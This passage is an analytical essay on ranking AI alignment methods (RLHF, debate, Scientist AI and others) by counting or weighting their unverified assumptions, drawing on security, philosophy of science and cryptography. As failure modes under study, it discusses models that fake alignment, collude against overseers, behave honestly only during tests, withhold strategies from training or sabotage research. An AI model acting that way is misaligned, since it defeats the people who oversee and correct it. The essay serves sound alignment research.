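# Counting and Weighting the Unverified Assumptions Behind AI Alignment Methods

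## The proposal to rank alignment methods by what they assume

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and an alignment method is a procedure for doing this. Most methods train a model, but some alter a finished model, and others require building a different kind of system from the start. Each method comes with a safety argument, the reasoning meant to show that a system built by that method is safe. Every safety argument relies on claims that it does not establish, which are called its assumptions. An assumption is unverified if nobody has adequate evidence for it under the conditions in which it must hold.

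In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a very common method, people judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, harmless outputs become more likely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this reasoning makes two strong assumptions, that human raters recognise good performance and that the reward model faithfully represents what they prefer. Both are plausible when the output is a recipe, but much less plausible when it is a long proof or a large piece of software that the rater cannot follow.

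Every alignment method relies on some list of unverified assumptions, so one way to compare methods is by their lists. A method that needs two unconfirmed claims looks like a better bet than one that needs nine. It is harder to say whether this comparison still works when made precise, and it helps to describe the methods first.

### Seven methods and what they take for granted

Dung and Mai picked seven methods as representative of current work, and the same seven serve as examples here. RLHF is one of them. Another, training on AI feedback, replaces or supplements the human raters with an AI evaluator, which grades outputs against a "constitution", a set of principles written by people. This is cheaper and extends to harder tasks, but the case for its safety assumes that the evaluator applies the principles as their writers meant them. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from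 Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) counts RLHF and Constitutional AI, the original form of training on AI feedback, among the dominant techniques. It also points out that developers using either technique usually train a model, test it on benchmarks and then describe it as aligned, without stating how much the benchmarks differ from the setting where people will use it.

Three further methods address how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor provides the training signal for a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. Experiments have found this effect on some tasks but not others. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and the winner receives the reward. This assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. In iterated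 amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can solve, a new system is trained to reproduce the combined result, and the process repeats. The argument for its safety is that every ability of the stronger system can be traced back to human supervision.

In representation engineering, researchers present a model with material about a concept such as honesty, look for a direction in its internal activity that tracks the concept, and strengthen or weaken that direction to change the model's behaviour. Dung and Mai note that this might fail if the behaviours that matter for safety have no stable internal representation. Scientist AI, a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a design for a system that explains observations and answers questions with explicit uncertainty but does not plan or act in pursuit of goals. It assumes that a system can become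 more capable at explanation and prediction without developing agency.

Dung and Mai write about failure modes rather than assumptions. A failure mode is a condition under which a method has a real chance of not providing safety, which is roughly the same as one of the method's assumptions being false. For example, if debate depends on truths being easier to defend than falsehoods, then one of its failure modes is that truths are not easier to defend.

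There is a much fuller list of assumptions for debate than these one-line versions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would have to defend before using a debate-trained system for research inside an AI company, where the system might sabotage the work. The argument has four claims: training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game; a system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps the error rate below a set bound during deployment; and, in this setting, that many errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

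These claims rest on assumptions that nobody can yet back up. The debaters must not hold back strategies that would earn them high reward, as a system might do to keep training from reinforcing those strategies. It must be impossible for either debater to win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find. Human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough. The protocol also assumes that small changes in the input probabilities do not upset the computation. Where this assumption fails, the protocol returns no answer, which makes the system less useful but not less safe, so it does not count as an assumption under the definition above. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch does not currently support a strong argument for safety.

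Their format, the safety case, is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment, whereas traditional ones cover a system from early design to decommissioning. If they are right, a list of assumptions taken from an AI safety case will tend to leave out those made during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an aspiration. As the practice spreads, there will probably be more lists of assumptions, and people will want to compare them.

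### The case for few assumptions

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* is the best-known argument for keeping such lists short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on alignment at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published this fictional dialogue in November 2017. In it, Coral, a computer security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is hard to write. Many programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia. A rarer skill is to see that a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and to look for mistakes in that story. This leads to the advice to rest the story "on as few assumptions as possible".

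The worked example is a computer that has to check passwords. The obvious design stores everyone's password in a file that is hard to access, which is secure only on the assumption that no attacker can read the file. Amber suggests encrypting it. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so the key is also on the machine, and the assumption is now that no attacker can read the key. Why not encrypt that key too, hide the second key somewhere else, and continue until there are seven keys?

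Coral answers that the chances of finding the keys are not independent. An attacker who has the encrypted file and the first key has probably bypassed the filesystem and is reading the disk directly, so they can read the other keys too. If a flaw that allows this exists with probability *q*, the attacker gets everything with probability at least *q*, however many keys there are. Extra keys may even raise *q*, because each needs its own code, and the bug that exposes the disk may be in the code that hides the fourth key.

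The better design stores a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored value. An attacker who reads the whole file still has nothing that the login system will accept, so the main argument for the system's security no longer assumes that the file is unreadable.

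The hashed design replaces one assumption with a better one, so on a strict count the number of assumptions stays the same. It assumes that the function is one-way, that users do not choose "password", and that nobody reads the password from memory while the user is logging in. Coral mentions all three. The last two also applied to the old design, so the only change is from "nobody can read this file" to "nobody can reverse this function". Any bug anywhere on the machine could break the old assumption, whereas the new one is a mathematical claim that cryptographers can attack in public for years before anyone relies on it. The designer can also keep protecting the file, so that an attacker has to defeat both the function and the filesystem.

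A simple count also handles the seven keys poorly. An attacker needs all of them, so the design is secure if even one stays hidden. In principle, the keys are alternative supports for the same conclusion, and adding alternatives should make an argument stronger. Coral grants that such redundancy has some value. A count correctly ranks the seven-key design below the hash, but more or less by luck, because it doesn't reflect the fact that one event defeats all the keys.

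Yudkowsky applied the lesson to AI with an example from his own conversations. He had suggested measuring how fast an AI system improves itself, in case a breakthrough came while the system was running overnight, and the other person thought such fast progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. A design that pauses after a set amount of improvement and waits for a programmer to check it does not depend on progress being slow. Similarly, a system limited to methods that an operator has approved does not need an operator quick enough to stop the bad ones. As with the hash, pausing replaces one assumption with another, because the measurement has to work, but Yudkowsky considered that a better problem to have. He expected the security lesson to apply to AI because strong optimization, like an attacker, can find rare flaws that would almost never come up by accident.

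Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an online encyclopedia article, makes the related argument that safety schemes with many moving parts are less likely to work. Its example is the German Enigma cipher machine. A reflector added in 1926 sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. This made the cipher more complicated but also easier to break, because no letter could stand for itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful. The history is good evidence that added complexity can do harm. It is weaker evidence about assumptions, because a machine with many parts can rest on one simple assumption.

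Yudkowsky did not propose counting assumptions. Near the middle of the dialogue, Coral adds that "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption". This rules out ranking methods by the number of assumptions alone, since a method with two assumptions can be better or worse than a method with one, depending on which assumptions are true.

### A table of methods and assumptions

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the name fvncc, proposed turning this into an explicit ranking. The comment appears under Quinn Dougherty's *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, a short post against the hope that computer-checked proofs could make AI safe. Dougherty published the post on 16 February 2023, so the comment came at least five years after Yudkowsky's dialogue.

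fvncc, who professed to be no expert, began with a different idea: take all the current alignment proposals, with the assumptions they implicitly make, and formalise them in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. The reply was discouraging. Most of the work in a young field happens in the word "implicitly", and formalisation only begins once somebody has admitted an assumption as a premise. After that, "Formal methods do not second guess assumptions." The post above makes the same complaint at greater length, arguing that the gap between the world and the specification does more damage than any gap between the specification and the program.

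Recent theory has the same limit. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard mathematical account of learning from examples to systems that learn from a limited set of stated requirements and must also satisfy others they never saw. The framework can address how many requirements a system needs to see, but its guarantees still depend on how well the whole family of requirements represents what people want, and on assumptions that connect the seen requirements to the unseen ones. The proofs take those assumptions as given and cannot check them.

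fvncc accepted the point about the real world and answered with the ranking. Draw up a table in which the alignment approaches are the rows and the assumptions are the columns, and mark which approach needs which. Then rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are "in aggregate". Progress would consist in replacing broad assumptions with better grounded ones. The example of a broad one was that pure self-supervised learning (training a model to predict missing parts of its data, such as the next word) does not produce strategic behaviour. fvncc thought this almost certainly unjustifiable in the real world and still a useful place to start. A later comment dropped the proof assistant and said that the main argument of each approach, in ordinary language, would do.

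The proposal is a few sentences in a comment thread, and fvncc filled in none of the cells. The closest work in the research literature is probably Dung and Mai's analysis, which compares seven methods against seven failure modes. They wanted to know which methods would fail together, and they did not rank them. fvncc also asks how well grounded the assumptions are, which is an important improvement on a bare count, but doesn't specify what "in aggregate" means.

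### Four candidate scores

Suppose a method has *n* unverified assumptions. For each one, let *p* be the probability that it holds. Let *t* be the degree to which a test available before deployment could show whether it holds, from 0 (no such test) to 1 (a decisive test). Let *d* be the probability that, if it fails, the system's overseers will recognise the failure in time to act. Each of these quantities can be used to define a score, with lower scores being better.

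| Score | Each assumption adds | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bare count | 1 | the length of the list |
| Weighted by probability | 1 − *p* | the expected number of false assumptions |
| Weighted by testability | 1 − *t* | how much of the list must go untested |
| Weighted by noticeability | 1 − *d* | how many failures to expect to miss if every assumption failed |

The probability weight accounts for Coral's remark. If one method has a single assumption with an even chance of holding, and another has two assumptions that each hold with probability 0.95, the first ranks better by bare count (1 versus 2), but the second ranks better by weighted score (0.1 versus 0.5).

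*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a strict definition as a starting point for testability. It calls a hypothesis about a model's alignment verifiable under a given evaluation only if no rival hypothesis would produce the same distribution of observations. If an honest model and a model that is honest only during tests would produce the same transcripts, then *t* is 0 for the assumption of honesty, and collecting more transcripts will not change it. A different kind of evidence, such as the model's internal activity, might raise it. So *t* depends on both the assumption and the tests used, and it can rise as testing methods improve.

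Even within one method, different assumptions can deserve different weights. Developers can test whether a reward model matches its raters by comparing it with fresh ratings. They can also test whether the raters recognise good work on tasks with known answers. But where the answers are not known, the raters' mistakes are likely to go unnoticed, because the people in a position to notice them are the raters who were fooled.

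Some of the scores can also be usefully combined. Summing (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) over the assumptions gives the expected number that fail without anyone noticing in time, which is arguably closer to what a developer wants to know than any of the four scores alone. Testability is harder to include, because the result of any test already run is part of *p*, and weighting by *t* as well would count it twice.

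All of these scores start from a given list of assumptions. But Coral later splits "nobody can guess the password" into smaller claims about how random the passwords are and how many guesses an attacker can make, which increases *n* even though the system has not changed.

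## When one assumption can be written as many

Coral's refinement of the password claim is one case of a general problem with granularity, meaning how finely an author divides a body of claims into separate assumptions. As an objection to the bare count, the problem has four premises:

1. An author can join any finite list of claims into a single claim by writing "and" between them.
2. An author can split any claim into two or more claims that together are equivalent to it.
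3. Joining and splitting leave the method, the systems it produces and the conditions under which its safety argument succeeds exactly as they were.
4. A score for a method should not change when nothing about the method has changed.

If all four are true, the bare count measures how somebody worded the safety argument, and it is not a score for the method.

The second premise is the least obvious. For any claim S and any consequence P of S, S is equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P, then S". For example, the claim that raters recognise good work of every kind is equivalent to the claim that they recognise good recipes, together with the claim that if they recognise good recipes, they recognise good work of every kind. An author can keep splitting claims this way, so the count has no upper limit. An author can also join all of a method's assumptions into one, so the lower limit is one. If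 two methods each have at least one unverified assumption, an author can therefore put either one ahead using accurate lists.

A defender of the count might reject the fourth premise and accept that the number describes a written argument. One method would then have as many scores as there are ways to write its argument, and anyone ranking methods would have to choose which version to use for each.

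The weighted scores have the same problem, because they also add up entries on a list. Suppose that the raters and the reward model are both reliable with probability 0.9. As a single claim, this adds 0.1 to the score weighted by probability. If an author splits it into two claims that never fail together, the two contributions still sum to 0.1. If the two always fail together, each contributes 0.1 and the total doubles. Splitting can never lower this score, so an author still does best by joining claims. (Multiplying conditional probabilities instead of adding avoids this, since the product is the same however the author divides the claim.)

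### What authors gain by being vague

An author who writes "the model generalizes well" has listed one assumption. A more careful author might write that the training examples cover the situations that arise in use, that the model has not learned a different rule that happens to give the same answers on those examples, and that people will not start using the model in new ways faster than its developers can retrain it. Counting assumptions gives the more careful author a score three times as bad, even though both authors are describing the same hope about the model.

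Something similar has already happened with debate. Dung and Mai's description of the method mentions one main assumption, whereas the safety case by Buhl and colleagues has four top-level claims, with further assumptions under them. Anyone who filled in a ranking from the short description would give debate a better score than someone who used the safety case, although the safety case is far more useful to a developer. (Thorough safety cases can also come out worse on some measures of confidence.)

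Counting assumptions probably harms research more than it distorts any single ranking. When a researcher discovers that a method depends on an unnoticed assumption, the method's list grows and its rank falls, even though people now understand the method better. Supporters of a method would have a reason to stop looking for its assumptions, and the methods with the shortest lists would tend to be those that few people had examined.

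### The password example in full

This can happen even when authors aren't trying to cheat. Near the end of Yudkowsky's MIRI dialogue, Coral suggests that Amber write down the story on which her belief in a system's security rests, then ask whether she believes each empirical assumption in it. Amber begins with the assumption that the login system works to keep out attackers. Coral objects that the entries should be neutral facts about the world, without words such as "works" or "enough" that depend on what the designer wants.

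"Nobody can guess the password" has the same fault, since it amounts to a belief that the attacker will fail. Coral replaces it with two claims, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries in total. Amber points out that "can" still sounds like a statement about success and failure. Coral agrees and replaces the second claim with three: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

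One attempt a second on each of 300,000 connections for 30 days comes to about 7.8 × 10¹¹ attempts. Fifty bits of entropy correspond to 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, equally likely passwords. The attacker therefore has a roughly 1 in 1,450 chance of guessing the password.

The calculation also depends on two details that the wording leaves out. The one-second limit has to apply to each connection separately. If it covers all connections together, the attacker gets only about 2.6 million tries in a month, however many connections there are, so the list is one claim shorter. The 50 bits must also hold for every password, not just on average. If half of all users choose "password" and the rest choose at random among 2⁹⁸ strings, the average is exactly 50 bits, but an attacker's first guess works half the time.

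A larger gap is that all three claims about tries cover only guesses made through the login page. An attacker who has copied the file of hashed passwords can test guesses on their own computer, where the one-second limit does not apply. At a billion guesses a second, they would get through all 1.1 × 10¹⁵ passwords in about 13 days. So the story needs a fifth claim, either that no attacker has the file or that the hash function is slow enough to make this impractical. Hashing made the file's secrecy much less important, but it still matters with 50-bit passwords and a fast hash.

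The number of assumptions has risen from one to four, or five with the stolen file, though the system hasn't changed. The reasoning is clearly better, because a designer can measure entropy when a user chooses a password, test the one-second limit, and look up how many machines attackers have controlled in the past. An estimate of the risk has also replaced the word "nobody".

Coral changed the claim as well as splitting it. The original could be true while some of the new claims are false, for instance if the passwords are weak but nobody attacks them. Coral warns Amber that removing goal-laden words "will involve changing the meaning of what you write down". The refined argument succeeds under narrower conditions than the original, so the third premise of the objection does not quite apply. But a count of four does not measure how much narrower those conditions are, and it would be odd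 to think worse of the login system because someone had explained why it might be secure.

### Counting the laws of nature

Philosophers of science encountered this problem when they tried to count laws. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, proposed that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. They also obey Graham's law of diffusion, and they have particular heat capacities. These were three separate facts until the kinetic theory explained them all by the fact that molecules obey the laws of mechanics.

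Friedman saw a problem with this as soon as he tried to define it. The three facts can be joined with "and" and counted as one. Saying that the joined sentence is "really" three laws because it is equivalent to three does not help, since any sentence is equivalent to a set of *n* sentences for any finite *n*. For example, a sentence S is equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P, then S", where P is any consequence of S.

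Friedman's solution was to count only claims that are independently acceptable. Roughly, two claims are independently acceptable if someone could have sufficient grounds for accepting one without having sufficient grounds for accepting the other. A law then counts as one law if it can't be divided into parts that are each acceptable independently of the whole. This rules out many artificial splits, because the only reason to believe "if P, then S" may be that one already believes S. The joined gas laws still count as several, because each has its own experimental support. On this account, a law explains others if accepting it lowers the number of laws counted this way. The account depends mostly on the notion of independent acceptability, about which Friedman admitted, "I don't have anything very illuminating to say".

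Philip Kitcher replied to Friedman in *Explanation, conjunction, and unification* (1976). As Roche and Sober describe his objection in *Explanation = unification?*, Friedman's definition implies that only an indivisible law can explain anything. But a conjunction of two separately supported laws, the Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics, explains how an ideal gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat. Roche and Sober consider this decisive against Friedman's formula, but they also show that a stricter notion of entailment, which excludes irrelevant content, would rescue the idea behind it.

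Roche and Sober think that independent acceptability is the deeper problem. Wesley Salmon had pointed out that, for any property H, "all F are G" divides into "all F that are H are G" and "all F that are not H are G". They consider two ways to decide whether these are two claims or one. If the answer depends on the evidence that somebody actually has, the same law can be one unit for one scientist and two for another. If it depends on evidence that somebody could have, every general law divides and there are no units left to count.

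If Friedman's test depends on actual evidence, it gives no reason to separate "the raters are reliable" from "the reward model is faithful" once an author has joined them, because both are unverified and nobody has sufficient grounds for accepting either. This problem would remain even if the dependence on evidence were otherwise harmless, as it might seem to be for assumptions about AI, since whether an assumption is unverified already depends on what evidence people have. Using possible evidence instead brings Salmon's problem back. An auditor could check the entropy of passwords on even-numbered accounts and not on odd-numbered ones, so the claim about entropy would count as two claims, then four, and so on.

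The test that works for accepted laws either merges unverified assumptions or divides them without end. Friedman's idea is still useful as a rough guide. Two assumptions should be listed separately if different experiments would support them, though someone has to decide which experiments to consider.

### One name for a whole family

Cryptographers have done the opposite, giving a single name to a very large number of assumptions. Much of their work uses a group, a set of elements that can be combined by an operation resembling multiplication. Raising a fixed element *g* to a secret power *x* is easy, but in well-chosen groups nobody knows a practical way to recover *x* from the result. The discrete logarithm assumption is that recovering *x* is infeasible. The closely related computational Diffie–Hellman assumption is that an attacker who sees *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ cannot feasibly compute *g*ˣʸ.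 Cryptographers have introduced many more related assumptions, often because a particular new scheme needed them.

*The Uber-Assumption Family* (Boyen, 2008) presents and extends a template for such assumptions that Boyen had developed with Dan Boneh and Eu-Jin Goh. In outline, a challenger picks some secret numbers and gives the attacker *g* raised to various polynomials in those numbers. The attacker must produce a group element whose exponent is another polynomial, the target. The uber-assumption is that this is infeasible whenever the attacker cannot build the target from the given elements by the permitted operations. Each choice of polynomials yields a different assumption. For example, taking *x* and *y* as the given polynomials and *xy* as the target yields computational Diffie–Hellman.

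A cryptographer could list ten assumptions from this family, or write "the uber-assumption holds" and list one. The single assumption is stronger, because it also covers the members of the family that the cryptographer did not need.

The members also differ in strength. *A Classification of Computational Assumptions in the Algebraic Group Model*, by Bauer, Fuchsbauer and Loss, compares them with a graded series of discrete logarithm assumptions. At grade *q*, the attacker must find a secret *z* after seeing *g* raised to the powers *z*, *z*², and so on up to *z* to the power *q*. Each higher grade gives the attacker more information, so it is a stronger assumption. The analysis covers only attackers who build every group element they output from elements they have received, and who reveal how they did it. Against such attackers, if the given polynomials have degree at most *q*, the corresponding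 member of the family follows from the assumption at grade *q*. The paper also proves that no reduction of the same algebraic kind derives the next grade from the one below.

Two schemes can therefore each rely on "one uber-assumption" while one of them relies on something considerably stronger. The name has also come to cover more over time, though a count of names would still be one. According to Bauer and colleagues, Boyen had already proposed a version in which the attacker chooses the target polynomial. Bauer and colleagues added cases in which the attacker does not have to state which polynomial that is. *The Uber-Knowledge Assumption* (2024) extended the family to knowledge-type problems, which concern what an attacker must know to produce a given output.

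Still, I would not put "the uber-assumption holds" in the same class as "the model generalizes well".

The template has an exact definition, so anyone can check whether a given assumption belongs to the family and how strong it is, which nobody can do with "generalizes well". Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) argued in *Cryptographic Assumptions* that their field badly needed ways to classify and compare assumptions. Their main principle was to rely on assumptions that are independent of the scheme they support. Assuming only that "this scheme is secure" gives a very short list but badly fails this test. The equivalent for an alignment method is "training by this method produces a safe model".

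### The choice of vocabulary

Even authors who never join or split assumptions can get different counts if they start with different words. Philosophers who study simplicity have long worried about this, and they often illustrate it with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the date to define "green".

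The same construction can reverse a ranking of alignment methods. Suppose the argument for one method assumes that the model is honest in deployment. The argument for another method, which screens finished models, assumes that the tests are accurate, meaning that a model is honest in deployment if and only if it is honest in tests.

Suppose the basic terms are "honest in tests" and "honest in deployment". The training method needs one claim, that the model is honest in deployment. The screening method needs two: if the model is honest in tests, it is honest in deployment, and if it is honest in deployment, it is honest in tests. Now suppose the basic terms are "honest in tests" and "accurately tested", where a model is accurately tested if it is honest in both settings or in neither. The screening method then needs one claim, that the model is accurately tested. The training method needs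 two, because it has to express "honest in deployment" in the new terms: if the model is honest in tests, it is accurately tested, and if it is accurately tested, it is honest in tests. Which method has fewer assumptions therefore depends on the vocabulary, although the assumptions themselves are the same.

Some vocabularies may well be better than others, and "honest in deployment" may well be a more natural basic term than "accurately tested". But people would then disagree about which terms are natural, and alignment research is a young field in which they still argue about what "honest" means.

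### Four repairs

The simplest fix is to make everyone use the same list. In fvncc's table, the columns are common to all the methods, so an author cannot improve a method's score by rewording its entry. Dung and Mai's seven failure modes work in much this way. The choice of columns is still arbitrary, however. If one method needs the assumptions in columns A and B and another needs only the one in column C, the second method looks better because it has one assumption rather than two. If column C is split into three more detailed columns, the second method has three assumptions and looks worse. Methods that researchers have studied closely will tend to have more detailed columns, so a shared list can still penalise them for having been studied.

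Coral's rule is to keep refining until no goal-laden words remain, which directly addresses vagueness. "The model generalizes well" would not be an acceptable entry, and neither would the debate safety case's assumption that judges reward correct answers reliably enough, until somebody replaced "enough" with an error rate. The rule also partly answers Amber's worry that asking "why do you believe that?" leads back to the Big Bang, because refinement can stop once the entries are neutral facts.

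But the rule sets only a minimum. The claim about 300,000 connections is neutral, and an author could still divide it into one claim about hijacked home computers and another about rented servers. An author could also join all of Coral's claims into one long neutral sentence. The rule is also very hard to apply to claims about AI. Yudkowsky tries it on "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone". He replaces this with the claim that training on a certain loss function will only reach a certain region of the possible weights, and that no weights in that region would work out how to kill the programmers. He then says this still contains too much goal-laden language, and the properties that define the region are placeholders. If Yudkowsky could not complete a short example of his own rule, authors are unlikely to manage it for seven methods.

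Another option is to standardize the depth of detail by having everyone answer "why do you believe that?" the same number of times. This would at least prevent comparisons between a one-line summary and a full safety case. In the password example, one round gives two claims. Coral's second round brings the total to four, but only because it doesn't question the claim about entropy. A consistent second round would question that claim too, and might split it into the claims that the system measures each password when the user chooses it and that users do not reuse passwords attackers already have, for a total of five. The steps of an explanation have no fixed size, so authors can reach the same depth with very different numbers of claims. Stopping when each claim corresponds to one planned experiment, which is Friedman's idea with an agreed list of experiments, seems more workable, at least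 within a single laboratory.

The last repair replaces the number of claims with the length of the shortest description of the assumptions in some fixed formal language. Joining claims with "and" then makes almost no difference to the score, and artificial splits add little, because a short description can generate the repetitive parts. A theorem also limits the effect of the choice of language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same text differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

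The constant does not depend on the text, which makes the theorem powerful for very long texts. But a list of assumptions is short, so the constant can easily be larger than the difference between two methods. No algorithm can compute the shortest description in general, so people would have to use approximations. Vague wording also gains an even larger advantage. "Nobody can guess the password" has 5 words, whereas Coral's four replacements, as she words them, have 46. To prevent this, the language would need to contain only precise basic terms, so that anyone who wrote "generalizes well" had to include a full definition. That requires an agreed vocabulary and a way to eliminate goal-laden words, neither of which the other repairs could supply.

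Combining the repairs would still help. People with no stake in any of the methods could fix the columns in advance, exclude entries with words like "well" and "enough", and give each planned experiment its own column. They could then divide the columns in several other reasonable ways and check whether the ranking of the methods changes. A lead of one or two assumptions usually won't hold up. Further splitting is guaranteed not to change the ranking of two methods only when everything one assumes is also on the other's list, because dividing a column then adds at least as many assumptions to the longer list as to the shorter one.

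## Comparing methods by count and by logical strength

Dung and Mai did not set out to rank their seven methods, but they call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these have the fewest failure modes. This judgment rests on an unweighted count from a table much like the one fvncc proposed.

The seven failure modes are:

- Safety tax: the method costs so much, in money or performance, that developers will not use it.
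- Capability growth: AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
- Deception: early in development, models start pretending to share their developers' goals (deceptive alignment).
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
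- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Generalization: a model behaves well in situations like those in its training and dangerously in others.

In the table below, × means Dung and Mai consider the method prone to the failure mode, – means they don't, and ? means they consider it unclear. The marks are the same in the first version of their paper (October 2025) and in the conference proceedings (July 2026). The last column gives the total for each row.

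| Method | Safety tax | Capability growth | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | × | × | – | × | × | × | 5 |
| Training on AI feedback | – | × | × | × | × | × | × | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | – | × | × | × | × | × | × | 6 |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × | 5, 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × | 2 |
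| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – | 1, 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | × | – | – | – | – | – | × | 2 |

A failure mode is roughly a false assumption, so each cross stands for an assumption. The match is loose because a failure mode only has to give the method a real chance of failing. Debate might still work despite some collusion, but an argument that assumes no collusion gives no support if any occurs.

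The totals also leave out many assumptions. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general failure modes, which very different methods can share, over specific ones, which affect a narrow family of methods. Debate requires truths to be easier to defend than falsehoods, and representation engineering requires stable internal representations. Both assumptions are specific, so neither has a column. This choice suits a study of which methods fail together, but it means that representation engineering's total of 2 omits some of its assumptions.

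The safety tax differs from the rest of the list because it concerns whether anyone will use a method, not whether the resulting system is safe. Dung and Mai's example is a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but few developers would agree to stop there. Anyone worried about what the whole industry will do should keep the column, but someone assessing one finished system could reasonably drop it. Scientist AI would then have no crosses and iterated amplification would have one.

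### How easily the order changes

Scientist AI ranks first only if unclear marks count as zero. If each counts as a full failure, its total is 3, behind representation engineering and iterated amplification at 2 each. If each counts as half a failure, all three methods tie. Representation engineering and iterated amplification have the same total, so the count alone gives no reason to call only one of them promising.

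The marks do not always match the written analysis either. The table has no cross for iterated amplification under deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both, because AI systems working on different sub-tasks could deceive people or cooperate against them. A later passage also lists it among the methods that early deception might undermine. Adding the two crosses would raise its total from 2 to 4.

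For Scientist AI, the table has a question mark under capability growth, but Dung and Mai conclude in the text that it is a failure mode. Agency might emerge by itself in a sufficiently capable system, and even a system without agency might manipulate people or help them do harm. If the question mark is changed to a cross, Scientist AI has 2 crosses and one unclear mark, so representation engineering either ties with it or comes first alone. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and a few mismatches between table and text matter little for their general conclusion that many methods share failure modes, but they can change a ranking in which the leader is ahead by one.

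Splitting the safety-tax column can also change which method ranks first. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated three taxes: lost performance, the effort and money spent on alignment, and the delay before release. A method can have a high tax of one kind and a low tax of another. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on, and the work took about nine months. But people on average preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, so for many uses the performance tax was negative.

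If Scientist AI and iterated amplification incur all three taxes, the split raises their totals to 3 and 4. Representation engineering has no cross in that column and stays at 2, so it now ranks first. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date, so there is precedent for using three columns.

There is also a case for two columns. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks separately whether developers can afford to train a system and whether the finished system is good enough to compete. With that division, Scientist AI and representation engineering would tie at 2. Readers of the forum version disagreed about whether the two questions are distinct. One argued that more training always improves performance, so only the efficiency of training matters, and another replied that most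 training eventually stops producing improvements. Scientist AI leads with one column, ties with two and loses with three, even if everyone assesses the method correctly.

### Comparing methods by what their assumptions imply

A comparison by logical strength avoids this problem. Method A assumes no more than method B if B's assumptions, taken together, entail A's. Whenever B's assumptions are all true, A's are too, so A's safety argument succeeds wherever B's does. A's assumptions are also at least as likely as B's to all be true, and showing this doesn't require estimating any probabilities. If A's assumptions do not also entail B's, A assumes strictly less.

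For example, suppose one method assumes that raters recognise good work of every kind, while another assumes two things, that they recognise good recipes and that they recognise good translations. The second method makes more assumptions, but together they are clearly weaker than the first method's single assumption.

How an author divides the claims doesn't affect this comparison. If B's author joins nine assumptions with "and", the resulting claim is true in the same situations as the nine together, so it entails the same things. An author can still change the comparison by changing what the claims mean, as Coral did when refining the password story, but then the comparison should change.

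However, many pairs of methods cannot be ranked by logical strength. RLHF assumes that raters recognise good work, and Scientist AI assumes that capability can grow without agency. Neither assumption entails the other, so the comparison does not show which method is more likely to work. Even when two methods can be ranked, the ranking does not show how large the difference is. It also applies to the safety arguments rather than the systems themselves, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails.

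### How cryptographers prove implications

Cryptographers routinely prove that one assumption implies another, usually with a reduction, which shows how anyone who could defeat one scheme could use that ability to defeat another. A standard example concerns public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The recipient publishes a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key for decrypting it.

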